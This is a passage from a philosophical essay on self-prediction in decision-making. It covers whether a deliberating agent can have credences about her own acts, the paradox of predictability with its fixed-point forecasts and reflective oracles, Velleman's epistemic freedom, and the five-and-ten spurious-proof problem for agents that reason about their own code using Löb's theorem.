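If the runner did this, she would pay up to the full stake for a ticket on running, so her credence that she will run would be 1. Staying in bed would no longer be a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it would no longer be an option, and she would have nothing left to choose between. Likewise, in every decision, a person would have only options that are permissible under the principles of rational choice, so those principles would never rule anything out. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he gives up the credences to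 avoid it.

Hájek rejects several steps of this argument. The runner needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, and 3 mornings in 10 are a good reason to doubt it. Even if she were certain, she might not yet know which choice is rational, since people deliberate to find that out. Similarly, someone who knew that the planning program always picks the plan with the higher score could still be unsure which plan it would pick until it had calculated the scores. Levi could reply that an ideally rational person would see the answer at once, but such a person would not need to deliberate.

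Hájek also points out that people can be certain they won't do something and still be able to do it. A diner who has settled on red wine can still order white. I think this is the most damaging objection, because Levi needs the weak thesis to infer from the runner's certainty that she has lost her other option. The objection is also very close to Hieronymi's distinction between what is certain and what is impervious to a person's efforts.

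### What would the number be for?

Spohn also had an argument that doesn't depend on bets. A person who is deciding compares how much she likes the likely results of each act and picks the act she likes best, so she doesn't need a probability for the act itself.

Hájek replies that some theories of choice use probabilities for acts. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of running depends on how likely each result is given that she runs. The theory defines the probability of a sore knee given that she runs as the probability that she runs and gets a sore knee, divided by the probability that she runs. Suppose this conditional probability is 0.2. If her credence in running is 0.3, the calculation is 0.06 ÷ 0.3 = 0.2. If her credence is 0.6, it is 0.12 ÷ 0.6 = 0.2. Her credence in running cancels out, so this is a weak example of a theory using that credence. Ramsey thought that a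 person could have the conditional probability without the two probabilities that define it here, and Hájek prefers to treat conditional probability as basic. Joyce agrees with Spohn that probabilities for acts play no part in justifying those acts.

They are much harder to avoid when an act is a sign of something that it doesn't cause. Suppose the runner thinks that she has a 0.1 chance of being short of iron if she runs and a 0.4 chance if she stays in bed. If *p* is her credence that she will run, then

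$$P(\text{shortage}) = 0.1p + 0.4(1 - p)$$

If *p* is 0.3, her credence in a shortage is 0.31, and if *p* is 0.9, it is 0.13. Conversely, if her credence in a shortage is 0.25, *p* must be 0.5. So if she has no credence about whether she will run, she can't have one about her iron either, unless she gives up her view of how the two are connected. Hájek's own example is a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. According to the strong thesis, he can't say how likely she is to worry until he has chosen.

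If running while short of iron would harm her, under causal decision theory she should consider how likely a shortage is. On Hájek's reading, she then needs a credence about whether she will run. Joyce denies that the theory requires anyone to make such predictions. Levi, unlike Hájek, counts the need for these credences against causal decision theory.

Brian Skyrms gives credences about one's own acts an even larger part, since in his model to deliberate is to revise them. Suppose a runner values running at 10 and not running at 8, and starts with a credence of 0.3 that she will run. She values her present state of indecision at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. Running is worth more than that, so she raises her credence, and she repeats the process until it is close to 1. With fixed values like these, the credences follow the values. They affect her decision when the values depend on them, as the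 value of running does if it would harm her when she is short of iron. Game theorists also use such credences. In the standard account of correlated equilibrium, in which players act on signals, each player has probabilities for her own acts as well as for everyone else's.

There are simpler reasons to allow such probabilities. Hájek imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities when one dean adds $10,000 to his offer. She hasn't decided yet, but she would naturally think she is now more likely to take that job. A diner still studying the menu can also judge that he is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port. The strong thesis would rule out even these modest comparisons.

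### Looking through the question

Hájek complains that, on the strong thesis, credences vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, with no new evidence to explain either change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think this is less alarming than it sounds. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking about it. One could say that she keeps her old credence, marked as out of date, or that she has none until she finishes. Anyone who takes time to update her beliefs will have gaps of this kind, and whether to call them gaps is largely a matter of terminology.

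But they think the thesis also contains a deeper truth, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to a question about the weather. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you consult your memory.

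Liu and Price argue that a person deciding what to do now has nothing separate to predict about that choice. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether he wants toast and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer the second question by considering his habits. After a week of his wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. On their account, asking what he expects to order now is just asking him again what he wants.

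This helps to explain why Joyce and Levi disagree less than they seem to. Joyce thinks a decision involves a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. As the runner comes to favour running, she becomes more confident that she will decide to run, and her growing confidence is evidence that she will. In this sense deliberation requires prediction. But Joyce also holds that a deliberating person may "legitimately ignore" her other evidence about what she is likely to do. Levi uses "prediction" for an estimate based on that other evidence. Both think the runner can decide whether to get up without considering what she did on the last ten mornings.

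Ratoff (2024) takes the opposite view, that practical reasoning is just predicting from the evidence what one will do. He would need to explain how the runner could reasonably decide to do something she has rarely done.

But transparency doesn't show that a deliberating person has no credence about her act. Liu and Price consider a guest whose phone predicts his orders, and reply that the phone isn't part of the agent because it takes no responsibility for his decision. But if he reads the forecast and believes it, the belief is his. The woman considering adoption believed her friend in the same way. In a 2015 talk, Price suggested that a deliberating person may have such credences in a "muted" form that doesn't guide her decision. Hájek rightly calls this a retreat from the strong thesis.

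Even the muted version is too strong if it means that a forecast can never be a reason to act. Joyce writes that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives the counterexample of Bob, who enjoys doing the opposite of what he or anyone else predicts. What Bob expects to do affects how much he would enjoy doing it, so he has a reason to consider his prediction when deciding, though he may then be unable to predict himself correctly.

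### Facts one neither observes nor controls

A more general proposal would restrict probability to facts that a person neither observes nor controls. She already knows what she has observed, so she doesn't need a probability for it, and she shouldn't treat what she controls as a fact to estimate. The usual arguments for coherent probabilities assume that a fact stays the same however strongly anyone believes it, which is not true of everything a person controls. For example, the sentence "You give this sentence a probability below one half" is true if she gives it 0.4 and false if she gives it 0.6.

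The proposal lets a person have a probability for how a coin landed under someone's hand, because the coin hasn't affected anything she has seen. She can also have one for the expansion of the Sun, because it doesn't depend on her. Critics object that detectives and historians need probabilities for past events, and that most future events don't depend on what anyone believes. These objections mostly misread the proposal, which doesn't classify events by when they happen.

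A coin with an unknown bias is a better counterexample. If she has watched a few tosses, the bias has affected what she saw, but she still doesn't know what it is and needs probabilities for its possible values. Critics also point out that the theorems used to derive probability theory from logic don't involve time, and that a model can include the believer when her beliefs affect the facts.

The main problem with applying the restriction to the runner is that the argument for it works only when her estimate itself changes what she does. Whether she runs depends on her choice, but it may not depend on her estimate. If she would make the same choice for the same reasons whether she put the chance at 0.3 or 0.6, her estimate can be as accurate as her friend's.

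### This morning's run and next month's

Supporters of the thesis usually apply it only to the act a person is deciding on now. Ramsey thought someone could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a question of fact, but only by "dissociating" her future self. Joyce likewise says a person is free to ignore evidence only in her present deliberation. Hájek doubts the thesis can be limited in this way. Suppose he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight, and believes he will choose the same way next Tuesday. If he has no credence about tonight's choice, he can't have one about next Tuesday's either.

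Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek missed the best version of the thesis because he concentrated on easy choices, such as which wine to order. She is more interested in decisions that are hard to carry out. Her main example, taken from Berislav Marušić, is someone thinking of running a marathon who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes she will stick to the training, she believes against her evidence. If she doesn't believe it, she seems unable to resolve sincerely to run. She seems forced to be irrational or insincere, or to avoid difficult decisions.

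Vavova compares this runner with another who is sure to do the training but has to win a place by lottery, with a 30 per cent chance of success. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. Vavova thinks the runners should see their own chances differently, because sticking to the training is up to the runner and winning the lottery isn't. Someone who treats her own perseverance like a lottery draw makes a factual mistake, and may fail because of it.

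On Vavova's view, the runner's record still matters, because she can learn from it how hard the training will be. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try without support and fail too. Vavova therefore argues that deliberation "complicates" prediction, and she offers two rough suggestions about how. One is that the runner's credence that she will fail may be lower than the chance of failure her record indicates. The other is that her record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, so she should be less sure that the chance it indicates is correct.

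Neither suggestion seems to give the runner a better number than the bookmaker's. If she raises her credence in success to 0.5 and buys ten tickets at 0.50 that each pay 1 if she succeeds, she pays 5 and can expect to win back 3. The other suggestion is true of a short record. If she has run on 3 mornings out of 10 and runs on the next one, her rate rises to 4 in 11, or about 0.36, whereas one more draw wouldn't change a lottery's published odds. But her rate changes that much only because ten mornings are a small sample. After a thousand mornings, one more run would hardly change it, even though running would still be up to her.

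Vavova's main insight is that the runner can act on the number, because she can still change the causes of her own failure, while the lottery entrant can only wait for the draw. She can do this without having a special credence about next month's training or giving up credences about it altogether. She can accept the bookmaker's 30 per cent and ask what went wrong in the other 70 per cent of cases.

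The original thesis is right only in part, and only about the act she is deciding on now. She can have a credence that she will get up this morning, but the price she would pay for a bet on it won't reveal that credence, and she can't use the credence to judge whether getting up is worth it. For next month's runs, a bet too small to affect her training would measure her credence quite well, and her record is the obvious basis for it.

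## Can an agent correctly predict a choice that responds to the prediction?

The bookmaker's 30 per cent can be accurate because the runner's training doesn't depend on it. Suppose he starts telephoning her every evening with the odds that she will run the next morning. If he says she will probably stay in bed, she may be annoyed enough to get up, or too discouraged to set the alarm. He now needs a forecast that is still correct after she has responded to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and there may be none, one or several, depending on how she responds. She has the same problem when she forecasts her own behaviour, because she knows the forecast when she acts.

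### When every prediction is wrong

If Bob enjoys doing the opposite of what anyone predicts, it is hard to tell him a correct prediction of what he will do. A machine can behave the same way. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes as input a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build, but it seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intellect which knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts could calculate the entire future. In a deterministic world, this intellect should be able to predict what the box will do, but if it has to feed its prediction into the box, the prediction will be false.

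Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, derive it in three lines. A predictor has to print either 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, and some time later a voter in a referendum chooses 0 or 1. If *P* is the printed number and *A* is the voter's choice, the predictor's task is to make sure that

$$P = A$$

The voter reads the slip before voting, and she always does the opposite of what people expect of her:

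$$A = \text{not-}P$$

Together these give

$$P = \text{not-}P$$

which is false whether *P* is 0 or 1.

More computing power doesn't help. Rummens and Cuypers allow the predictor exact knowledge of the initial state of the universe, unlimited memory and the ability to finish any calculation in time. They then add a rule that it prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The voter will therefore choose 1, and the predictor can work this out. But it still can't print 1, because the voter would then choose 0.

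Some earlier writers imagined the predictor and the voter recalculating in turn, each allowing for the other's last move, until the faster one won. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by fixing in advance when the predictor must print its answer. Without a deadline, the predictor could wait until the voter no longer had time to react, and its answer would hardly count as a prediction.

An observer outside the universe would have no trouble. Rummens and Cuypers call this external predictability, and they contrast it with embedded predictability, where the predictor is part of the universe it is predicting. If *U*₀ is the initial state of a deterministic universe, the laws fix both the printed number and the vote:

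$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

An external observer makes a separate prediction, *P**, which is correct if *P** = *A*. That gives three equations in three unknowns, so there is always a solution. With the default rule, for example, *P* is 0 and *A* is 1, so the observer correctly predicts 1. The embedded predictor is correct only if *P* = *A*, which adds a third equation without adding a third unknown. The first two equations already determine *P* and *A*, so the third may not hold.

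An embedded predictor can still do well if its prediction has little effect on what it predicts. Astronomers are part of the same universe as Jupiter, but their calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit. The friend at the corner is also embedded, but can predict the runner fairly well if the friend says nothing to her.

### What is the source of the problem?

Keeping a prediction secret doesn't always work, because a contrary person may be able to work it out for herself. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) made this point and brought the paradox wide attention. When an insurance agent turns down a bad driver, for example, the driver can tell that the agent expects him to have another accident, and he may start driving more carefully. Scriven imagined someone with all the predictor's data and enough computing power to repeat the predictor's reasoning,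 who could therefore defy even a secret prediction. He concluded that the data must imply either a false prediction or none at all, so some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that Scriven confuses what follows from the data with what the predictor can derive without changing the result. In their example, the complete data do imply that the voter will choose 1.

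David Lewis and Jane Richardson had found a different gap in Scriven's argument in 1966, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do while the avoider works out what the predictor will predict, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. They accept that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and vice versa. It doesn't follow that both could finish against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other. Scriven needs both to finish. If only the predictor does, the avoider never learns the prediction and can't defy it, and if only the avoider does, the predictor fails just because it was too slow.

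This is a good objection to Scriven, but it doesn't affect the box with two lights. The box receives the prediction as input, so it has almost nothing to calculate.

Ismael's own explanation is that no part of the universe can know enough to do what Laplace imagined. In Newton's physics, any list of past events is consistent with different futures unless one adds that nothing else exists, because some unlisted object could exert a force. No amount of observation can establish that the list is complete. In relativity, influences can't travel faster than light, so an event can depend only on a limited region of its past. This region is always larger for the box's flash than for the earlier prediction, so something the predictor could not have detected may affect the flash.

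In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need knowledge, because it could correctly guess the complete state of the universe. If it then calculated correctly and fed the result into the box, its prediction would still have to be wrong, and a lack of knowledge wouldn't explain why. Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in 2016 and later dropped. On this view, laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens, including what the box does, rather than making it happen. Someone who guesses the laws and gives the box a prediction based on that guess helps determine what the laws are, in a way that makes the guess wrong.

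Dorst's explanation requires that facts about the future don't exist yet, and he admits that philosophers don't usually combine this view of time with this view of laws. He also grants that, strictly speaking, there is no paradox, since a perfect predictor and a working box can't both exist in the situation described. But he thinks it would be better to explain why they can't.

The predictor seems to fail mainly because its answer is the box's input, which Ismael includes in her account as interference. A shortage of information can't be the main reason, whatever the laws of nature are. A bystander who knows nothing about distant stars can see which prediction goes into the box and say correctly which light will flash, and the predictor has the same information about the box.

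The philosopher Victor Gijsbers, as Takács reports in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, thinks the paradox of predictability has the same structure as a proof from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were one, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. Gijsbers concludes that the paradox can arise even if nobody reveals the prediction, and even if the predictor is outside the universe. If something inside the universe can run the predictor's algorithm, it can do the opposite of the result.

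Rummens replies in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022) that Gijsbers's example works, but that not all the others depend on it. In some versions, a program could calculate everything. With the default rule, for instance, everyone can calculate that the slip will show 0 and the voter will choose 1. He also finds Gijsbers's example too artificial to show much about how people deal with each other. Rummens seems right about the voter and the box, which need no theory of computation. Gijsbers's argument matters where secrecy is supposed to let the predictor succeed.

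Takács sides with Gijsbers and argues that the real difficulty is predicting oneself. She imagines Peter, whose brain works like clockwork and who has a computer that calculates what he will decide. When he reads the result, his brain changes, so the calculation no longer describes it. Any new calculation would be out of date as soon as he read it. The argument is flawed because a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he loves paella and the screen shows that he will order it, he can read the prediction and still order the paella.

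None of this proves that anyone has free will. A simple circuit can defy every prediction it receives, and few people would call it free. A correct prediction doesn't take away anyone's freedom either. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and he does so because he sees no good reason not to. He seems just as free as if nobody had predicted it. Takács counts unpredictability as a necessary condition of free will, but she also defines "scientific determinism" to include predictability from within. Refuting scientific determinism in this sense does not refute determinism itself, since the contrary voter's choice was fixed all along.

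The examples of Peter and the voter both fit Rummens and Cuypers's general equation, *P* = *f*(*P*), where *f* describes how the act depends on the prediction. They think that such equations usually have no solution. But with two options, there are only four possible versions of *f*. A person can choose 0 whatever the prediction is, choose 1 whatever it is, choose the predicted option or choose the other one, and only the last rules out a correct prediction. With ten options, about 65 per cent of the possible versions of *f* allow at least one correct prediction. These proportions don't show how often real people are contrary, but they suggest that Bob is the exception.

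### When one probability is right

A forecaster may be able to avoid the paradox, even for someone like Bob, by announcing a probability. Scriven didn't think this would help. He wrote that if the predictor says a contrary person will pick from the first half of her options 70 per cent of the time, she can do so 30 per cent of the time instead.

Let *r*(*p*) be the chance that the runner will run after hearing that the probability is *p*. Scriven's strategy is

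$$r(p) = 1 - p$$

If the bookmaker says 0.7, the chance that she runs becomes 0.3, and if he says 0.3, it becomes 0.7. But if he says 0.5, it stays at 0.5. Over a hundred mornings with that forecast she will run about fifty times, so the forecast is accurate, though not very informative.

She could make an exception when the forecast is 50 per cent, and run on nine out of ten of those mornings. No forecast would then be correct. But this requires her behaviour to jump. She runs 51 per cent of the time when she hears 49 per cent, 90 per cent of the time when she hears 50, and 49 per cent of the time when she hears 51.

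Two papers published in 1954, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that without a jump there is always a correct forecast. The condition is that *r* is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the response. The proof is short when there is only one number to forecast. Consider the difference

$$d(p) = r(p) - p$$

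Because a chance must lie between 0 and 1, *d* can't be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1. If *r* is continuous, so is *d*, and it can't change sign without passing through zero. So *d* is zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and there *r*(*p*) = *p* and the forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several numbers at once.

Simon was interested in election polls, which can affect the vote by attracting people to the likely winner or to the underdog. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters would support a candidate if there were no poll, and that for every point above 50 in the published forecast she loses half a point to sympathy for her opponent. If the pollster publishes 60, she gets 55. If *P* is the published figure, the pollster needs

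$$P = 60 - 0.5(P - 50)$$

The solution is about 56.7, and a pollster who publishes that figure will be right.

If farmers hear that a crop will be expensive, they plant more of it and the price falls. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that if an economist could predict the price correctly in private, a correct public prediction was also possible, provided that the price depended continuously on the forecast and stayed within limits. The economist would also have to know how farmers respond.

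A bookmaker can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. If he starts with a forecast of 0.3 for the contrary runner, she will run on 70 per cent of mornings. If he then changes his forecast to 0.7, she will run on 30 per cent, and he can alternate between the two forecasts indefinitely. Moving only halfway towards each new result works better, and in this case takes him straight to the correct forecast of 0.5.

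Continuity is also less natural for one person's decision than for an electorate's. If the runner's response to each forecast were fully determined and the bookmaker knew all the causes, *r*(*p*) would always be 0 or 1 and could change only by jumping. It can be continuous if she tosses a coin, or if *r*(*p*) is a frequency over many mornings that differ in ways the bookmaker doesn't know about, such as how well she has slept.

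Computer scientists have used randomness to avoid the paradox. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question specifies a program and a threshold. The oracle has to answer "above" if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold, and "below" if it is below. If the two are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random.

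A contrary program can query an oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above or below ½. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers "above" and 1 if the oracle answers "below". Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers "above", so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were more than ½, the oracle would always have to answer "above", which would make 1 − *q* equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *q* were less than ½, the oracle would always have to answer "below", which would make 1 − *q* equal to 1, also a contradiction. So *q* must be ½. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is free to answer at random.

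Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a relative of Brouwer's theorem to show that an oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. Agents with access to one can therefore reason about each other, and about themselves, without running into the paradox. But no ordinary program can do everything the oracle does. The oracle also doesn't predict which number the contrary program will output. If it had to, the program would prove it wrong, just as the box proves Laplace's intellect wrong.

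### When several are right

Many people respond to forecasts in the opposite way to Bob, and confidence makes them more likely to succeed. Suppose that the runner runs on 20 per cent of mornings when she thinks the probability is below 0.5, because she stays up late and leaves her shoes in the cupboard. When she thinks it is 0.5 or more, she gets ready the night before and runs on 90 per cent of mornings:

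$$r(p) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ 0.9 & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 would each be correct. (Continuity guarantees a fixed point, but a function that jumps, like this one, can also have one.) She could not work out which of the two to believe even from perfect evidence about how she responds to forecasts. Her friend might be able to guess that she will settle on 0.2, because she is a gloomy person. But if the friend told her so, she would have another forecast to respond to.

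If she follows her record, she will end up at the lower accurate estimate. She has run on three mornings in 10, so she starts with an estimate of 0.3. Believing this, she runs on only 20 per cent of mornings, so she lowers her estimate to 0.2, which is accurate. She may feel that the evidence left her no alternative, but if she had started at 0.6, she would have reached 0.9, which would have been just as accurate.

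The philosopher David Velleman called the latitude people have in cases like this "epistemic freedom". In a 1989 paper with that title, he argued that someone making a decision can be entitled to believe any one of several incompatible things about what she will do, because whichever she believes will come true as a result. On his view, only one of the beliefs will turn out to be true, and earlier causes may already have determined which one she will adopt. But she wouldn't have been mistaken to adopt another, and Velleman thought that people confuse this freedom with freedom from causes.

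Ismael reaches a similar view from the paradox. A machine can't correctly answer "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", but any answer it displays to "What answer are you about to display?" will be correct. She compares making a decision to answering the second question, because whatever a person decides, they can't be wrong about what they have decided. Ismael thinks that when truth doesn't favour one answer over another, the person can choose according to their preferences.

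But deciding to do something doesn't guarantee doing it. Ismael notes that her decision to raise her right hand in a second's time strongly affects whether she will, while her decision about when to wake up tomorrow has a weaker effect because her will sometimes fails. She suggests deciding first and then estimating how likely one is to follow through, though she calls this only a start. A runner who usually breaks her resolutions can be certain that she has resolved to run and should still think she probably won't.

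### Is this wishful thinking?

Velleman may seem to let people believe whatever they like. Paul Grice had already worried in 1971 that if intending to do something involved believing, without evidence, that one would do it, intention would be a kind of licensed wishful thinking.

The charge is unfair because the runner can choose only either 0.2 or 0.9, not any number she likes. If she tells her friend that she is certain to come, her estimate is too high, and the friend will wait in vain on one morning in ten. If she says 0.6, her estimate is too low. A lottery entrant has no such choice, because his odds are the same whatever he believes.

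She also has to know what *r* is, which is a more serious restriction. If she doubted herself on all ten mornings, her record doesn't show what happens when she is confident. Three runs in 10 would be unsurprising if her chance was 0.2 each time, but her chance may also be about 0.3 whatever she believes, and then a forecast of 0.9 would be false.

She can find out by being confident for a week. Suppose she expects to run on five mornings and manages only one. If her chance was 0.9 each morning, the probability of doing this badly is less than 1 in 2,000, whereas if it was 0.3, the probability is more than a half. So she can use evidence to learn whether there are two fixed points, though not to decide which to prefer. If she still believes 0.9 after a week like that, she is thinking wishfully, and epistemic freedom doesn't justify her belief.

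*On decision-prediction fixed points*, an informal post on a discussion forum, is less careful about this. Its main example is self-confidence, where people who think they are competent put effort into improving and those who think they aren't don't. The post concludes that some beliefs are arbitrary, so one might as well choose the most productive ones. It also claims that nobody who could predict herself well enough would suffer from weakness of will, which it connects with proofs about one's own acts. A commenter correctly objected that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do otherwise. If the runner's chance of running is 0.3 whatever she believes, she can predict herself perfectly and still stay in bed most mornings against her better judgment.

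It is also unclear whether the belief itself gets her out of bed. She runs more often when she is confident because she then goes to bed early and puts her shoes by the door. If she could decide to do these things without an opinion about whether she will run, she wouldn't need to choose a belief. She would have one forecast if she prepares and another if she doesn't, both supported by evidence. On Velleman's view, she can't fully separate the decision from the belief, because deciding to run already involves expecting to run.

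Anna Salamon separates them by distinguishing two things that people call belief. In *Believing In*, she describes a test session at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. She asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions, and they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At the time she thought they were confused, but she later decided that believing in something was a useful activity with its own rules. An ordinary belief is like a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect. Believing in something is like a pledge on Kickstarter, where people promise money to projects that can go ahead only with enough support. A baker can believe in his new bakery, and commit fully to it, without being very surprised if it fails.

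Unlike Velleman's runner, someone who believes in a project in this sense doesn't need a correct forecast of it. When Salamon has a difficult email to write, she may believe in finishing it in three hours, although she knows it will probably take longer. The target helps her decide how long to spend looking for a word or whether to rewrite a paragraph. If somebody needs to know when the email will arrive, she can give them her longer estimate.

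This largely answers the charge of wishful thinking, because a pledge isn't a claim that the outcome is likely. People can still use the language of pledges to mislead others, so Salamon proposes asking whether the words would have the same effect if listeners could see how the speaker came to say them. When the head of a small company talks up its prospects to his staff, he should pass this test if he is inviting them to join a plan he thinks is worth the effort, but he will fail it if he is giving them a rosier forecast than he believes. The runner passes if she tells her friend, "I've run on 3 mornings out of 10, but I'm going to put my shoes by the door and act as though I'm coming tomorrow."

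Salamon's evidence that people can keep pledges and forecasts apart is mostly her own experience. She says she used to find it hard to try fully for a goal she didn't expect to reach, and that she learned to do it by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. People who haven't learned this may perform better only if they really expect to succeed, in which case believing in a goal would not fully replace believing that they will achieve it.

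The post *Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else* takes its title from Yudkowsky's advice to rely on plans instead. A commenter on the post suggests that groups may have a special reason to blur the distinction between beliefs and plans. Suppose some friends want to start a band. Each privately thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of success if everyone stays and almost none if anyone leaves, and each would consider it worth the effort at 50 per cent. They all worry that someone's estimate will eventually fall below 50 per cent and he will quit. If they all announce that they are certain to succeed, quitting becomes embarrassing, and they may trust each other enough to begin. The commenter also sees drawbacks. Other people may invest because of the exaggeration, and the members may carry on long after they have all privately lost hope, because each thinks that saying so would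 be a betrayal.

In this example, a forecast of either 70 per cent or almost zero could be correct, depending on whether the members stay. Certainty would be wrong in both cases, so epistemic freedom doesn't cover the certainty they announce. They don't need to exaggerate anyway, because they are worried about somebody leaving. They could each promise to stay for a year if the others do the same, and keep telling anyone who asks that the band has a 70 per cent chance.

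## How can an agent compare acts when it can prove which one it will take?

If forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 would both be correct for a runner, she can end up at 0.2 just because she started near it. A computer program can get stuck in a similar way, even when it knows everything about its situation and only has to pick the larger of two sums of money. It can prove a statement that leads it to take the smaller sum, and the proof is valid only because the program takes that sum.

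Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It has the source code of its world and of itself, which is possible because a program can contain a description of its own code. The world pays the agent whatever it takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

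$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \ \text{ and } \ (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

Here *A* is the bill the agent takes, *U* is its payoff, and *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and the $10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none and take the $10.

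### How a valid proof leads to the wrong bill

The arrow is the "if" of formal logic, where "if this, then that" is true whenever the condition is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statements "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $1 million" are both true.

Let *S* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". Suppose there were a proof of *S*. The agent would find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5. It would get 5, so the first half of *S* would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true.

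This doesn't yet show that *S* has a proof. But the agent knows both programs, so it can go through the same reasoning and prove the sentence "if *S* is provable, then *S*". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is enough. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some sentence *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P*. With □*P* standing for "*P* is provable", the theorem is

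$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

Putting *S* in place of *P* gives a proof of *S*. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The theorem is surprising because □*P* → *P* only means that *P* is true if the system can prove it, so one might expect the system to prove this for every sentence *P*. The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "□*L* → *P*", which Gödel had shown how to construct. Suppose *L* is provable. Then □*L* → *P* is provable, because it is equivalent to *L*, and □*L* is provable, because the system can check its own proofs, so *P* is provable. This shows that □*L* implies □*P*, and the system can prove this implication. If it can also prove □*P* → *P*, it can prove □*L* → *P*, which is equivalent to *L*. It can then prove □*L*, and therefore *P*.

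Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of *S* spurious, although it contains no logical mistake. *S* is true, because the agent takes the $5. A longer search wouldn't help, because it would find the same proof.

### What the argument needs

The agent has to know its own program as well as the world's, and it has to be able to prove that it will find a proof of *S* if one exists. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the agent this ability with an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given sentence is provable. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks a policy by asking what would follow if its own algorithm adopted it.) Real agents have no such device, but limited computing power doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem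 for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

The agent's program also has to favour the $5 in some way. Readers of *Decision Theory* (2018), an online post by Demski and Garrabrant, asked why the same reasoning doesn't prove the reverse sentence, that taking the $10 yields 10 and taking the $5 yields 0. Even if the agent proved this, it would take the $10 only if it also found no proof in favour of the $5. To rule out such a proof in advance, it would have to prove that its own logic is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

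Benson-Tilsen's agent treats the two bills much more evenly, but a programmer could still favour one by accident when choosing how to break ties. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it tries a payoff of 0 first for both bills and takes the $5 if there is a tie. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would record 0 for the $10, since anything follows from a false condition. It would record either 0 or 5 for the $5, and would take the $5 in both cases. So if there were a proof that it won't take the $10, it wouldn't take it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If ties go to the $10 instead, Benson-Tilsen's main theorem implies that the agent takes the $10.

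In a world this simple, an agent that looked for short proofs first would be safe, because proving that each bill pays its face value is easy. But Vladimir Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that spurious proofs can be shorter than ordinary ones. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before paying the 10. An ordinary proof that the better act pays 10 has to cover that calculation, while a spurious proof can omit it because the proof depends on the agent never taking that act.

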